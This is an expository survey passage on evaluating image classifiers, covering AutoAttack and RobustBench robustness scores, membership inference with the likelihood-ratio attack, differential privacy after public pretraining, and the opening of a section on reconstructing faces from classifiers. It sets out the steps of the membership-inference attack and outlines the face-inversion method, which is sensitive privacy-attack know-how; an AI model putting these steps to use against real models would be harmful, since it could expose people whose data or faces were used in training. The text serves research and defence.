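*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the standard test, AutoAttack, which is designed to need no tuning. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD, the attack that developers use in adversarial training. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on that size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better images, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

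The first Auto-PGD attack tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1. The attack can fail if all of a network's class scores are multiplied by 1,000. The network's answers stay the same, but the winning probability gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy, this attack left 79.67% of the test images correctly labelled, although the true robust accuracy was at most about half that.

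The second attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if every score is 1,000 times larger. The ratio becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one particular wrong class at a time, and it tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which presumes a dataset with at least ten classes. On the same CIFAR-10 defence, this attack left only 41.16% of images correctly labelled.

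The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label and then checks whether that change is within the budget. It also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 tries. Because it needs only the classifier's scores, it can work even when a defence hides the gradient. On the MNIST classifier of Madry and colleagues, for example, Square Attack left 88.56% of the images correctly labelled, compared with 90.57% for each Auto-PGD attack.

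An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly at the start and all four attacks fail on it. The combined score can therefore be lower than the score from any single attack, because different attacks break different images. A 2019 defence called bilateral adversarial training had 92.80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its developers reported 58.6% robust accuracy. The four attacks separately left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of the images correctly labelled, but only 29.35% were robust to all four. FAB was the strongest single attack, but the others broke 184 images, out of 10,000, that it missed.

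Such overestimates were common. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that had no random components, and 48 of them had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

Researchers sometimes shorten AutoAttack to save time, which affects comparisons with the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which gives scores about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. All the models in that paper get the same shortened test, so comparisons among them are fair, but half a point is nearly the whole gap between the two best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench.

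### Tailored attacks and the top of the ranking

Because AutoAttack is fixed, developers can tailor a defence to it, and that defence may not be robust to other attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score and its lowest score from any attack, and ranks models by the lowest score.

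The organisers also flag an entry as possibly unreliable if Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three have finished. Square Attack uses less information about the network than the others, so it should rarely find much that they missed. The organisers adopted this rule after testing a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack lowered the score left by the other three attacks by more than 10 points, to 18.50%, and running it with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

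Adaptive attacks have also changed which models lead the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models and ranks versions of a defence called MeanSparse as the most robust on all four attack tracks, but those results come from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. The adaptive attack on it replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. When models are ranked by their lowest known scores, MeanSparse leads none of the tracks.

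| Track | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known score | Current leader, lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

The current leader on both CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks is the base network to which MeanSparse added its operation. The addition appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, but it gave no improvement under the adaptive attack.

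As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024, so its leader may not be the best defence available. The leader, a network from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale, trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. RobustBench notes this but does not count synthetic images as extra data. Models ranked on the same test set may therefore have trained on different amounts of data.

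*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate robustness. The paper examines defences that pair every class with a dummy class, so a ten-class network has 20 outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". The developer trains the network to label ordinary cats "cat" and adversarially altered cats "dummy cat". In use, the program translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers count as correct.

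Suppose that an image gets scores of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". An attack that only tries to push "cat" below some other class can lower its score to 3 and stop, because "dummy cat" is now highest. But the program still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to raise "dog" or another wrong class above both cat scores. Yu and colleagues therefore combine two losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy, and minimise the network's confidence in both. The weight on the true class is

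α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_dummy))),

where c controls how sharply the weight responds to the difference between the two scores, and the dummy gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. The attack thus concentrates on whichever of the two is currently higher.

Against one such defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack gave 58.61% robust accuracy. The tailored attack gave 32.01% after 100 steps, and a longer version gave 29.52%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy for the same kind of defence fell from 25.20% to 10.55%. For another variant on CIFAR-10 it fell less, from 50.18% to 39.83%. The 58.61% from AutoAttack would just beat the best leaderboard score for a network of that size, 58.50%. The defence is not on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but nothing in Yu and colleagues' description of it would break the three admission rules. The rules exclude known ways of misleading an attack, but developers can find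 new ones.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A robustness paper normally reports the clean and robust accuracy of the defended model, but not the clean accuracy of the same network without the defence, so readers cannot tell how much the defence lowered clean accuracy. For comparison, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for an undefended network of the same design, or of a related design where no exact match existed. The last two columns of the table give the average loss in percentage points.

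| Track | Budget (ε) | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, all matches | Clean accuracy lost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

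The means include every defence that developers submitted between 2018 and 2024, even failures such as the four CIFAR-10 defences with less than 2% robust accuracy. The top of the ranking is a better guide for someone choosing a defence today. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy there is about 20 points above the mean.

The CIFAR-100 loss of 17.47 points is probably too large. Only 10 of the 38 models on that track have an exact match, and at least one of the approximate matches looks wrong. Bunzel puts the best CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its undefended counterpart. That implies 95.34% for the counterpart, but the paper gives the same figure for that stand-in network on CIFAR-10. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The loss of 13.96 points from exact matches is a safer figure, although ten models are a small sample, and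 it is still well above the losses on the other tracks.

The average losses rise to 12.01 points on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), 7.71 on CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), 29.47 on CIFAR-100 and 17.88 on ImageNet when the comparison is with the best undefended classifier of any design. Part of this larger gap is due to the newer designs of the best undefended classifiers, not to the defences. But the larger gap is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to deploy a defended model, because the company would be giving up the best classifier it could otherwise use.

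One model on the ℓ2 track has a clean accuracy of 95.74%, which is 0.96 points above the undefended network that Croce and colleagues use for comparison but 3.76 points below the best classifier in Bunzel's survey. The ℓ2 model used extra training data, which tends to improve both clean and robust accuracy.

### Why scores from different tracks do not form one ranking

Average robust accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes. But the ImageNet budget is only half as large, so the higher average doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers are harder to fool. In Croce and Hein's tests, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy from 9.92% to 47.97%.

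Several other differences affect the comparison, not all in the same direction. More classes give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, and larger images give it more pixel values to change. But ImageNet has over 20 times as many training images as either CIFAR dataset, which should make robustness easier to learn. The tracks also contain different models. Even within the ImageNet track, developers can choose their network's input resolution, while ε stays the same.

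CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fairer comparison, because their images are the same size and their ℓ∞ tracks use the same attack budget. The leading CIFAR-100 model has a CIFAR-10 counterpart with the same design and training method. Robust accuracy is 70.69% for the CIFAR-10 model and 42.66% for the CIFAR-100 model. Part of this difference comes from clean accuracy, which is 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100. But the attack also does more damage on CIFAR-100 relative to clean accuracy. The share of correct answers that survive it, calculated as robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is about 76% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100.

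### The common-corruption tracks

RobustBench has separate tracks for common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, with 15 types at five strengths. An ordinary network labels 73.46% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the best entry labels 92.78% correctly. On ImageNet the figures are 39.48% and 67.55%. Networks trained to resist attacks can do worse than ordinary ones on some corruptions. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 74.4% of images correctly at the highest strength of fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the corruptions on CIFAR-10, so the average can hide a serious weakness to one of them. Because developers may tailor their methods to the 15 familiar corruptions, the organisers added a second ImageNet set in 2022,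 with 12 corruptions that take account of the scene's three-dimensional layout. They still rank entries by the original set.

### Flaws in the test images

A standardised attack cannot correct for problems in the images, such as the copies of training images that Barz and Denzler found in the CIFAR test sets. In their abstract, they say this affects 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's, slightly more than in their detailed counts. Other standard datasets have the same problem. *Training on test data* (2019) describes removing 5.98% of Fashion-MNIST's test images because they were too similar to training images.

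Copies could inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, because adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. If the 3.3% of test images that are copies behaved like training images, they would raise the score by about 0.033 × (93 − 43.5), or 1.6 points. This estimate is rough, since many of the copies are not exact. The inflation would be larger than the 0.61 points between the top two CIFAR-10 models, but it would affect both, so the copies probably change the scores more than the ranking.

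Wrong labels have the opposite effect, because they cause right answers to be counted as errors. The best clean accuracies put a rough limit on the size of this effect. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey agrees with 99.50% of the test labels, so at most 0.5% of the labels can be wrong in ways that the classifier has not learned to reproduce. On ImageNet the best agreement is 91.00%, so up to 9% of the labels could be wrong in this way, although some of the disagreements must be the classifier's mistakes. Even if all of them were due to wrong labels, this would explain less than a quarter of the failures of the most robust ImageNet model, which gets about 40% of the images wrong under attack.

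The two best ImageNet models have robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000. A few wrong labels or a different random choice of test images could reverse their order. For a score near 60% on 5,000 images, the standard error from the choice of images is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000), or about 0.7 points. Two models tested on the same images tend to fail on many of the same ones, so the uncertainty about their difference is usually smaller, but six images are still too few to establish which model is better. AutoAttack's randomness adds much less uncertainty, about 0.02 points.

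Developers have tested nearly a hundred of the listed defences on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they keep the design choices that score well. The surviving methods may therefore come to suit those images better than other photographs of the same objects. A new test set can reveal this, because nobody has used it to select methods. Recht and other researchers collected one for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.1.

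Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original test set tended to have higher robust accuracy on all three. The CIFAR-10.1 result is the most informative, because the other two sets reuse CIFAR-10 images, which made some agreement inevitable. The correlation suggests that progress on the leaderboard is mostly real, but it does not show that models would score as high on new images, since every model could lose several points without the ranking changing.

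### The case for keeping the benchmark fixed

These imperfect test sets are worth keeping mainly because they make results from different years comparable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best model from 2024 has 73.71%. That gain of almost 30 points would be hard to interpret if the images, budget or attack had changed. The known flaws in the test sets have a much smaller effect. Replacing the copied images hardly changed the ranking of ordinary classifiers, though a ranking by robustness might change more.

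AutoAttack gives everyone the same minimum test with a predictable amount of computation. Adaptive attacks cannot take over this role because they need an expert to study one defence at a time, and two experts may try equally hard and get different results. Running AutoAttack before publication would have exposed most of the inflated claims that Croce and Hein examined. A defence that passes it may still be weak, as the dummy-class results show, so a high score from a new type of defence deserves little trust until someone has tested it with an attack designed for that type.

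RobustBench's organisers could also publish a corrected score next to each original one, which would keep the historical comparison. Barz and Denzler have published versions of both CIFAR test sets without the copies, and RobustBench offers 75 defended CIFAR-10 models for download on its main track. At 12 hours per model, testing all 75 on the corrected images would take about five weeks on one graphics processor, though the largest networks would need longer.

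A good leaderboard score is a starting point for choosing a classifier to deploy, but Croce and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee safety in real use. Their attacks alter a digital file directly, which is realistic when users upload pictures to a website. Attackers who target a camera in the street usually change physical objects instead, and these changes can be far larger than 8/255.

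## Membership inference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) can identify about 16% of a classifier's training images on CIFAR-100, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on GTSRB's German traffic signs. Those figures are for ordinary training, and common measures against overfitting cut the two CIFAR figures to 3.5% or less. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced LiRA, which is still the usual reference for testers who have the compute to train enough shadow models. Researchers disagree about how much such results on public photographs reveal about real privacy risks.

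### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Carlini and colleagues first tried the simple loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% clean accuracy. The attack was right about membership 60% of the time, but its most confident predictions of membership were worthless, since only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members.

A single loss threshold fails because images differ in difficulty. A network has a low loss on an ordinary picture of a horse whether or not it trained on that picture. LiRA instead estimates, for each image, how confident a network would be if it had trained on that image and if it had not.

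1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the models train on the image in question and half do not. One set of shadow models can serve for all images, provided that each image is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models for each CIFAR dataset.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker records the confidence c, which is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and converts it to log(c/(1 − c)). Confidences crowd together near 0 and 1, and the conversion spreads them into something close to a bell curve. A confidence of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
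3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the image and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker sends the image to the target model, converts its confidence to a score s in the same way, and computes the likelihood ratio N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²), where N is the height of the normal curve at s.
5. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker declares the image a member. The threshold is set to keep the false positive rate at a chosen level, such as 0.1%.

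Suppose that for an odd picture, a boat on dry land, the two normal curves have means of 4.5 (trained on it) and 1 (not trained on it), both with a standard deviation of 1. The target model is 98% confident, which gives a score of 3.9. That score is about 54 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, so the boat is probably a member. For an ordinary horse, the means are 6 and 5, with the same standard deviation. The target is 99.5% confident, which gives a score of 5.3 and a ratio of only 0.8. An attack based on loss alone would rank the horse as more likely to be a member than the boat, because the target is more confident about the horse.

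A threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at any given false positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates this optimum because it has to estimate the two distributions and reduces each model to a single number.

Carlini and colleagues added the components one at a time on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the plain loss attack found 0.0% of members. A separate threshold for each image raised this to 1.7%, the logarithmic conversion to 1.9%, and the normal distributions to 5.6%. Averaging over mirrored and shifted copies of the image, which the network was probably also trained on, raised it to 8.4%. A version that needs less computation leaves out the shadow models trained on the image and tests only whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a model that was not trained on it. This version found 7.1%,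 and the attacker can train all the shadow models before knowing which images to test.

### How leakage varies with the dataset and the training

In the original tests, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.001%, it found 2.2% and 11.2%. The CIFAR-100 network had a larger generalisation gap, 40 points against 10, which fits the usual link between overfitting and leakage. But the gap does not determine how vulnerable a network is. The ImageNet network had a gap of 35 points and was harder to attack at low false positive rates than the CIFAR-10 network. Among CIFAR-10 networks with identical gaps, some were 100 times as vulnerable as others.

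*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) repeats the attack with three kinds of training. The ordinary version follows the original set-up. The second adds measures against overfitting, including dropout, stronger limits on the size of the network's weights, and more random changes to the training pictures, such as rotating them or pasting in patches of other pictures. The third also uses transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and briefly trains it further on the new dataset. Each of the 256 networks was trained on a random half of the images and took a turn as the target, while the others served as its shadow models.

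The last two columns of the table give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. One version of LiRA uses separate variances for each image, while the other uses the same variances for all images, which makes the estimates steadier.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Members found, own variances | Members found, shared variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9% | 93.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
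| CIFAR-10, against overfitting | 98.8% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, plus transfer learning | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 96.8% | 69.3% | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, against overfitting | 79.8% | 68.2% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, plus transfer learning | 92.7% | 83.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.27% | 0.32% |
| GTSRB, against overfitting plus transfer learning | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.11% | 0.23% |

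Most of the leakage on the CIFAR datasets disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez report a 20-fold total reduction on CIFAR-10, but their comparison uses the version of the attack with separate variances throughout. A sensible attacker would switch to shared variances once they work better, and the reduction is then about twelvefold.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's training accuracy is only 6 points above its test accuracy, so it would pass the 10-point test for overfitting, yet it leaks the membership of a tenth of its training images. The accuracy gap doesn't show this leak because accuracy doesn't reflect the network's confidence in its predictions. The network's average loss on test images was 71 times its loss on training images, and the measures against overfitting reduced that ratio to 1.9. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success tended to rise with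 the loss ratio across 41 configurations, and they propose the ratio as a warning sign that doesn't require running an attack. The ratio is less useful for comparing datasets, since the ordinary CIFAR-100 network had a ratio of only 10 but leaked more than the CIFAR-10 network.

The traffic signs seem almost immune to membership inference, which Jebreel and Sánchez attribute to how well the networks generalise. Another reason may be that GTSRB contains runs of 30 pictures of the same sign. After a random split, a typical non-member has about 15 pictures of its sign among the members, so leaving one picture out of training would hardly change the network's confidence on it. A low score on GTSRB therefore doesn't show that an attacker couldn't tell whether a particular sign was in the training set. That is closer to what people would want to know about their own face or medical scans.

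The CIFAR-100 figure for ordinary training, 15.8%, is also far below the 27.6% from 2021. Much of the difference is probably because the older network had fitted its training images perfectly and reached only 60% clean accuracy, while Jebreel and Sánchez kept the version of each network that did best on validation images. A LiRA score on CIFAR-100 therefore means little without details of how the network was trained.

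### The same pictures with fewer classes

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different photographs, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the labels. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept CIFAR-100's pictures but merged its 100 classes into its 20 broader superclasses, so that maples and oaks, for example, were both labelled as trees. They ran 14 attacks on networks trained with each set of labels, and 13 were less accurate with the superclasses.

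LiRA's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members fell from 74.15% to 67.56%, and its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 2.50% to 0.46%. The true positive rate of an attack based on a modified measure of the network's uncertainty fell further, from 8.92% to 0.50% at the same false positive rate. Only a version of the BlindMI attack improved, with its accuracy rising from 68.40% to 70.91%.

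Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the attacker having less information, because a network with fewer classes outputs fewer probabilities. That cannot be the main reason for LiRA, which needs only the confidence in the correct class. A smaller generalisation gap is a more likely explanation. Both networks labelled practically all their training images correctly, but clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the superclasses, which shrank the gap from 38 points to 25. Each superclass also has five times as many training images as a fine class, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of examples per class.

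When Chen and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, LiRA's accuracy rose to 78.85%. A network cannot infer a random label from other images, so it can only learn it by memorising the image, which makes the image easy to recognise as a member of the training set.

LiRA found 2.50% of members on ordinary CIFAR-100 in Chen and colleagues' tests, compared with 15.8% in Jebreel and Sánchez's. Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models, and Carlini and colleagues had found that LiRA gets worse quickly with fewer than 64. The comparison between label sets is still fair because both were tested with the same number of shadow models, but the study's finding that simpler attacks beat LiRA may not hold for an attacker with more computing power.

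### How often an accusation is correct

Someone who acts on an accusation needs to know its precision, or how likely it is to be correct. With p as the share of members among the candidates, this is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose that an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% tests 100,000 candidates.

| Share of members (p) | Members found | Non-members accused | Precision |
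|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

An accusation multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, here 100. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50%. The value of p depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows that a hospital trained a model on half of its patients' scans starts at 50% for each patient, while one who tests people at random starts far lower. The standard test fixes p at 50% by using equal numbers of members and non-members.

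The example is very close to LiRA's real performance on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Jebreel and Sánchez measured precision of 99.0%, 91.9% and 51.2% at the same three values of p. When the network was trained with measures against overfitting, the version of LiRA with shared variances had precision of 97.0%, 79.2% and 26.6%. Adding transfer learning lowered these figures to 89.2%, 48.2% and 7.9%, so when one candidate in a hundred is a member, more than nine in ten of the images LiRA identifies as members are not.

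An attacker can raise the threshold to label fewer images as members, with less risk of error. Carlini and colleagues set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which an outside attacker could not do. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore used the median threshold from the shadow models. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, which allows no false positives among about 25,000 non-members. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack still found 4.0% of members, with 94.7% precision at p = 1%. With measures against overfitting, the shared-variance version found 0.6%, with an average precision of 80.1%. That precision had a standard deviation of 21.5 points across target models, so an attacker cannot tell whether the threshold suits a particular target.

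On GTSRB, the ordinary network leaked about 0.03% of its members at this setting, or roughly eight images out of 26,000. Precision was 59% at p = 1% and 72% at p = 10%.

### Weak threat or exposed individuals

Jebreel and colleagues, whose critical review shares authors with the LiRA retest, conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They set four conditions for an attack: the target model has a generalisation gap of at most 10 points, its clean accuracy is within 5% of the best known, the attack's precision is at least 95% at p = 10%, and the attack needs a reasonable amount of computation, which for them rules out any attack that needs two or more extra models. None of the 61 published attack-dataset pairings meets all four. Only 10 of the 37 pairings with enough information meet the condition on the generalisation gap, and only 16 of the 61 meet the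 one on precision. LiRA on CIFAR-10 meets both but fails on accuracy, because the target was 9.5 points below the record, and on computation.

The condition limiting an attack's computation seems too strict for small classifiers. Jebreel and Sánchez trained all 256 CIFAR-10 shadow models in about 29 hours, which would hardly deter a determined attacker. The objection to training time is much stronger for a network that takes weeks to train.

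The review also sets a condition for the data, based on what membership can disclose. If a training set covers only part of a population, several people may match what the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If it covers the whole population, everyone is already known to be in it. The argument is convincing for tables of ages and postcodes, but less so for photographs and scans, where an attacker who holds the actual image is unlikely to confuse it with someone else's. Jebreel and colleagues also accept that disclosing membership alone can violate privacy when the dataset comes from, for example, an addiction treatment programme.

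The main opposing argument predates the review and comes from Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024). In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, they object to averaging over a dataset at all, because a person whose record leaks gains nothing from the model protecting nearly everyone else. They illustrate this with an absurd defence that publishes whether one image was in the training set and reveals nothing about the rest. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the standard test would barely detect the leak, and adding more images would make the defence look even better.

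To test whether real networks behave like this, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. Every image was therefore a member for about 10,000 networks and a non-member for the others, so they could compute separate true and false positive rates for each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members across the dataset. For the most exposed image, it detected membership in 99.9% of the networks trained on it.

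The precision formula gives a much higher value for that image than for the average one. With a true positive rate of 99.9%, an accusation is correct 99% of the time at p = 10% and 91% of the time at p = 1%. Most accusations are doubtful because members are rare, but this rarity hardly protects the people at greatest risk. An attacker can also get some idea of which images are exposed, because the two distributions from the shadow models lie far apart for those images.

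Few images are this exposed, and even among the 500 most vulnerable, the overall true positive rate was 63%. Many of these 500 have wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or show something unusual, such as a ship on land or an aeroplane without wings. In a medical dataset, the most vulnerable records might be those of patients with a rare disease or a wrong diagnosis, for whom a leak could matter most.

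Aerni and colleagues used ordinary training, so their result does not show whether measures against overfitting would protect the exposed images. There is some evidence on each side. They tested five published or commonly suggested defences, including RelaxLoss, which limits overfitting directly by keeping the training loss above a floor. When they adapted the attack to each defence and aimed it at the most vulnerable images, they found roughly ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation had, and none of the defences was effective.

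Jebreel and Sánchez trained their set of CIFAR-10 networks 12 times with measures against overfitting, changing only the random seed. In at least one run, 401 images each met a strict standard: the attack detected the image in at least half of the networks that had trained on it and never falsely flagged it in the others. No image met the standard in all 12 runs. Jebreel and Sánchez infer that vulnerability is not a fixed property of an image. But they acknowledge that this does not make any particular model safe, and a company usually deploys just one. LiRA's ranking of images by vulnerability was also much more stable than the list of images it flagged. Neither group measured per-image rates over thousands of networks trained with measures against overfitting.

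Such a measurement would take a great deal of computing power, but Aerni and colleagues offer a substitute that needs less. The tester gives 500 training images random wrong labels, trains 64 networks with each of these images in half of the training sets, and measures the attack on those images alone. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the result closely matched that for the most exposed image. The tester has to choose images that suit the defence, because a method that ignores labels during most of its training would not memorise wrong ones.

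Carlini and colleagues accept that CIFAR-10 is not sensitive, but defend it as a way to learn how networks memorise. They consider the shopping and hospital records of Purchase-100 and Texas-100 less informative, despite their apparent relevance to privacy, because those datasets are too simple. This is a reasonable defence for comparing attacks or training methods. It does not justify assuming that a leakage rate measured on CIFAR-10 applies to a hospital's scans, which have their own unusual cases and their own number of images per class.

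### Private training after public pretraining

*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), which shares two authors with LiRA, criticises CIFAR-10 as a test of privacy protection. It examines differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. The strength of the guarantee is written ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. This ε is unrelated to an attacker's perturbation budget, which has the same symbol. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each image's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which lowers accuracy.

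Pretraining on public data appears to prevent most of this loss of accuracy. Without pretraining, the best ImageNet classifier with differential privacy that Tramèr and colleagues cite has 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8. Another, pretrained on 4 billion pictures from the web, reached 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1, about the same as the best classifier trained on ImageNet alone without privacy protection.

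Researchers often test the same approach by pretraining on ImageNet and then training privately on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues point out that every CIFAR-10 class also exists in ImageNet. The network can already recognise a cat or an aeroplane before private training, and mainly has to adjust to smaller, blurrier pictures. A high score may therefore reflect good public pretraining and little progress in learning from private data. Tramèr and colleagues expect sensitive data to look less like the public web. One large model trained on web images reached only 59.6% accuracy on a medical dataset without further training, slightly better than guessing. They recommend testing on sensitive data that has been released for research, such as the MIMIC hospital records.

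Their objection is about differential privacy, but it also affects how to read Jebreel and Sánchez's transfer-learning results. Those networks were also pretrained on ImageNet and needed little new information from the training images to label CIFAR-10, so they had less to memorise. Transfer learning reduced the leakage much less on CIFAR-100, from 3.1% to 2.4%. It might protect a hospital even less if its scans look nothing like ImageNet, although no experiment here tested that.

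Differential privacy during the later training does not protect the pretraining images, and the LiRA tests counted only the CIFAR or GTSRB training images as members. A network could therefore have a strong differential privacy guarantee and do well in the LiRA tests, yet still reveal photographs it memorised from ImageNet, which Tramèr and colleagues note includes pictures of children. People in such collections may never have agreed to the use of their photographs for training, even if the photographs were publicly accessible.

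## Reconstructing faces from classifiers trained on FaceScrub and CelebA

Researchers usually test model inversion on face classifiers because each class is one person, so a reconstruction succeeds if that person is recognisable in it. An attacker who inverts one class of a FaceScrub or CelebA classifier may learn what a particular person looks like, whereas inverting the "frog" class of a CIFAR-10 classifier produces a picture of some frog and reveals nothing private. However, the leakage reported for the same defence can more than double if researchers change the attack's settings, the dataset or the program that evaluates the reconstructions.

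### How the standard test works

The usual attack comes from Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*. They compare the attacker to a sketch artist who draws a face from what the model has learned. The attack aims to recover features such as hair colour, wrinkles and the distance between the eyes, not to copy a training photograph. Copying is harder, and Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* that even the most advanced attacks fail to reconstruct many individual training images.

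The attacker has a full copy of the target model, for example from a stolen device that unlocks by face recognition. The attacker searches the images that a face generator can produce for one that the model scores highly as the chosen person. Adjusting pixels directly to raise the score fails on modern networks, because many high-scoring images don't look like faces.

1. The tester takes a generator that someone has already trained on public portraits, usually the Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) collection, which has no people in common with FaceScrub or CelebA. The generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic face.
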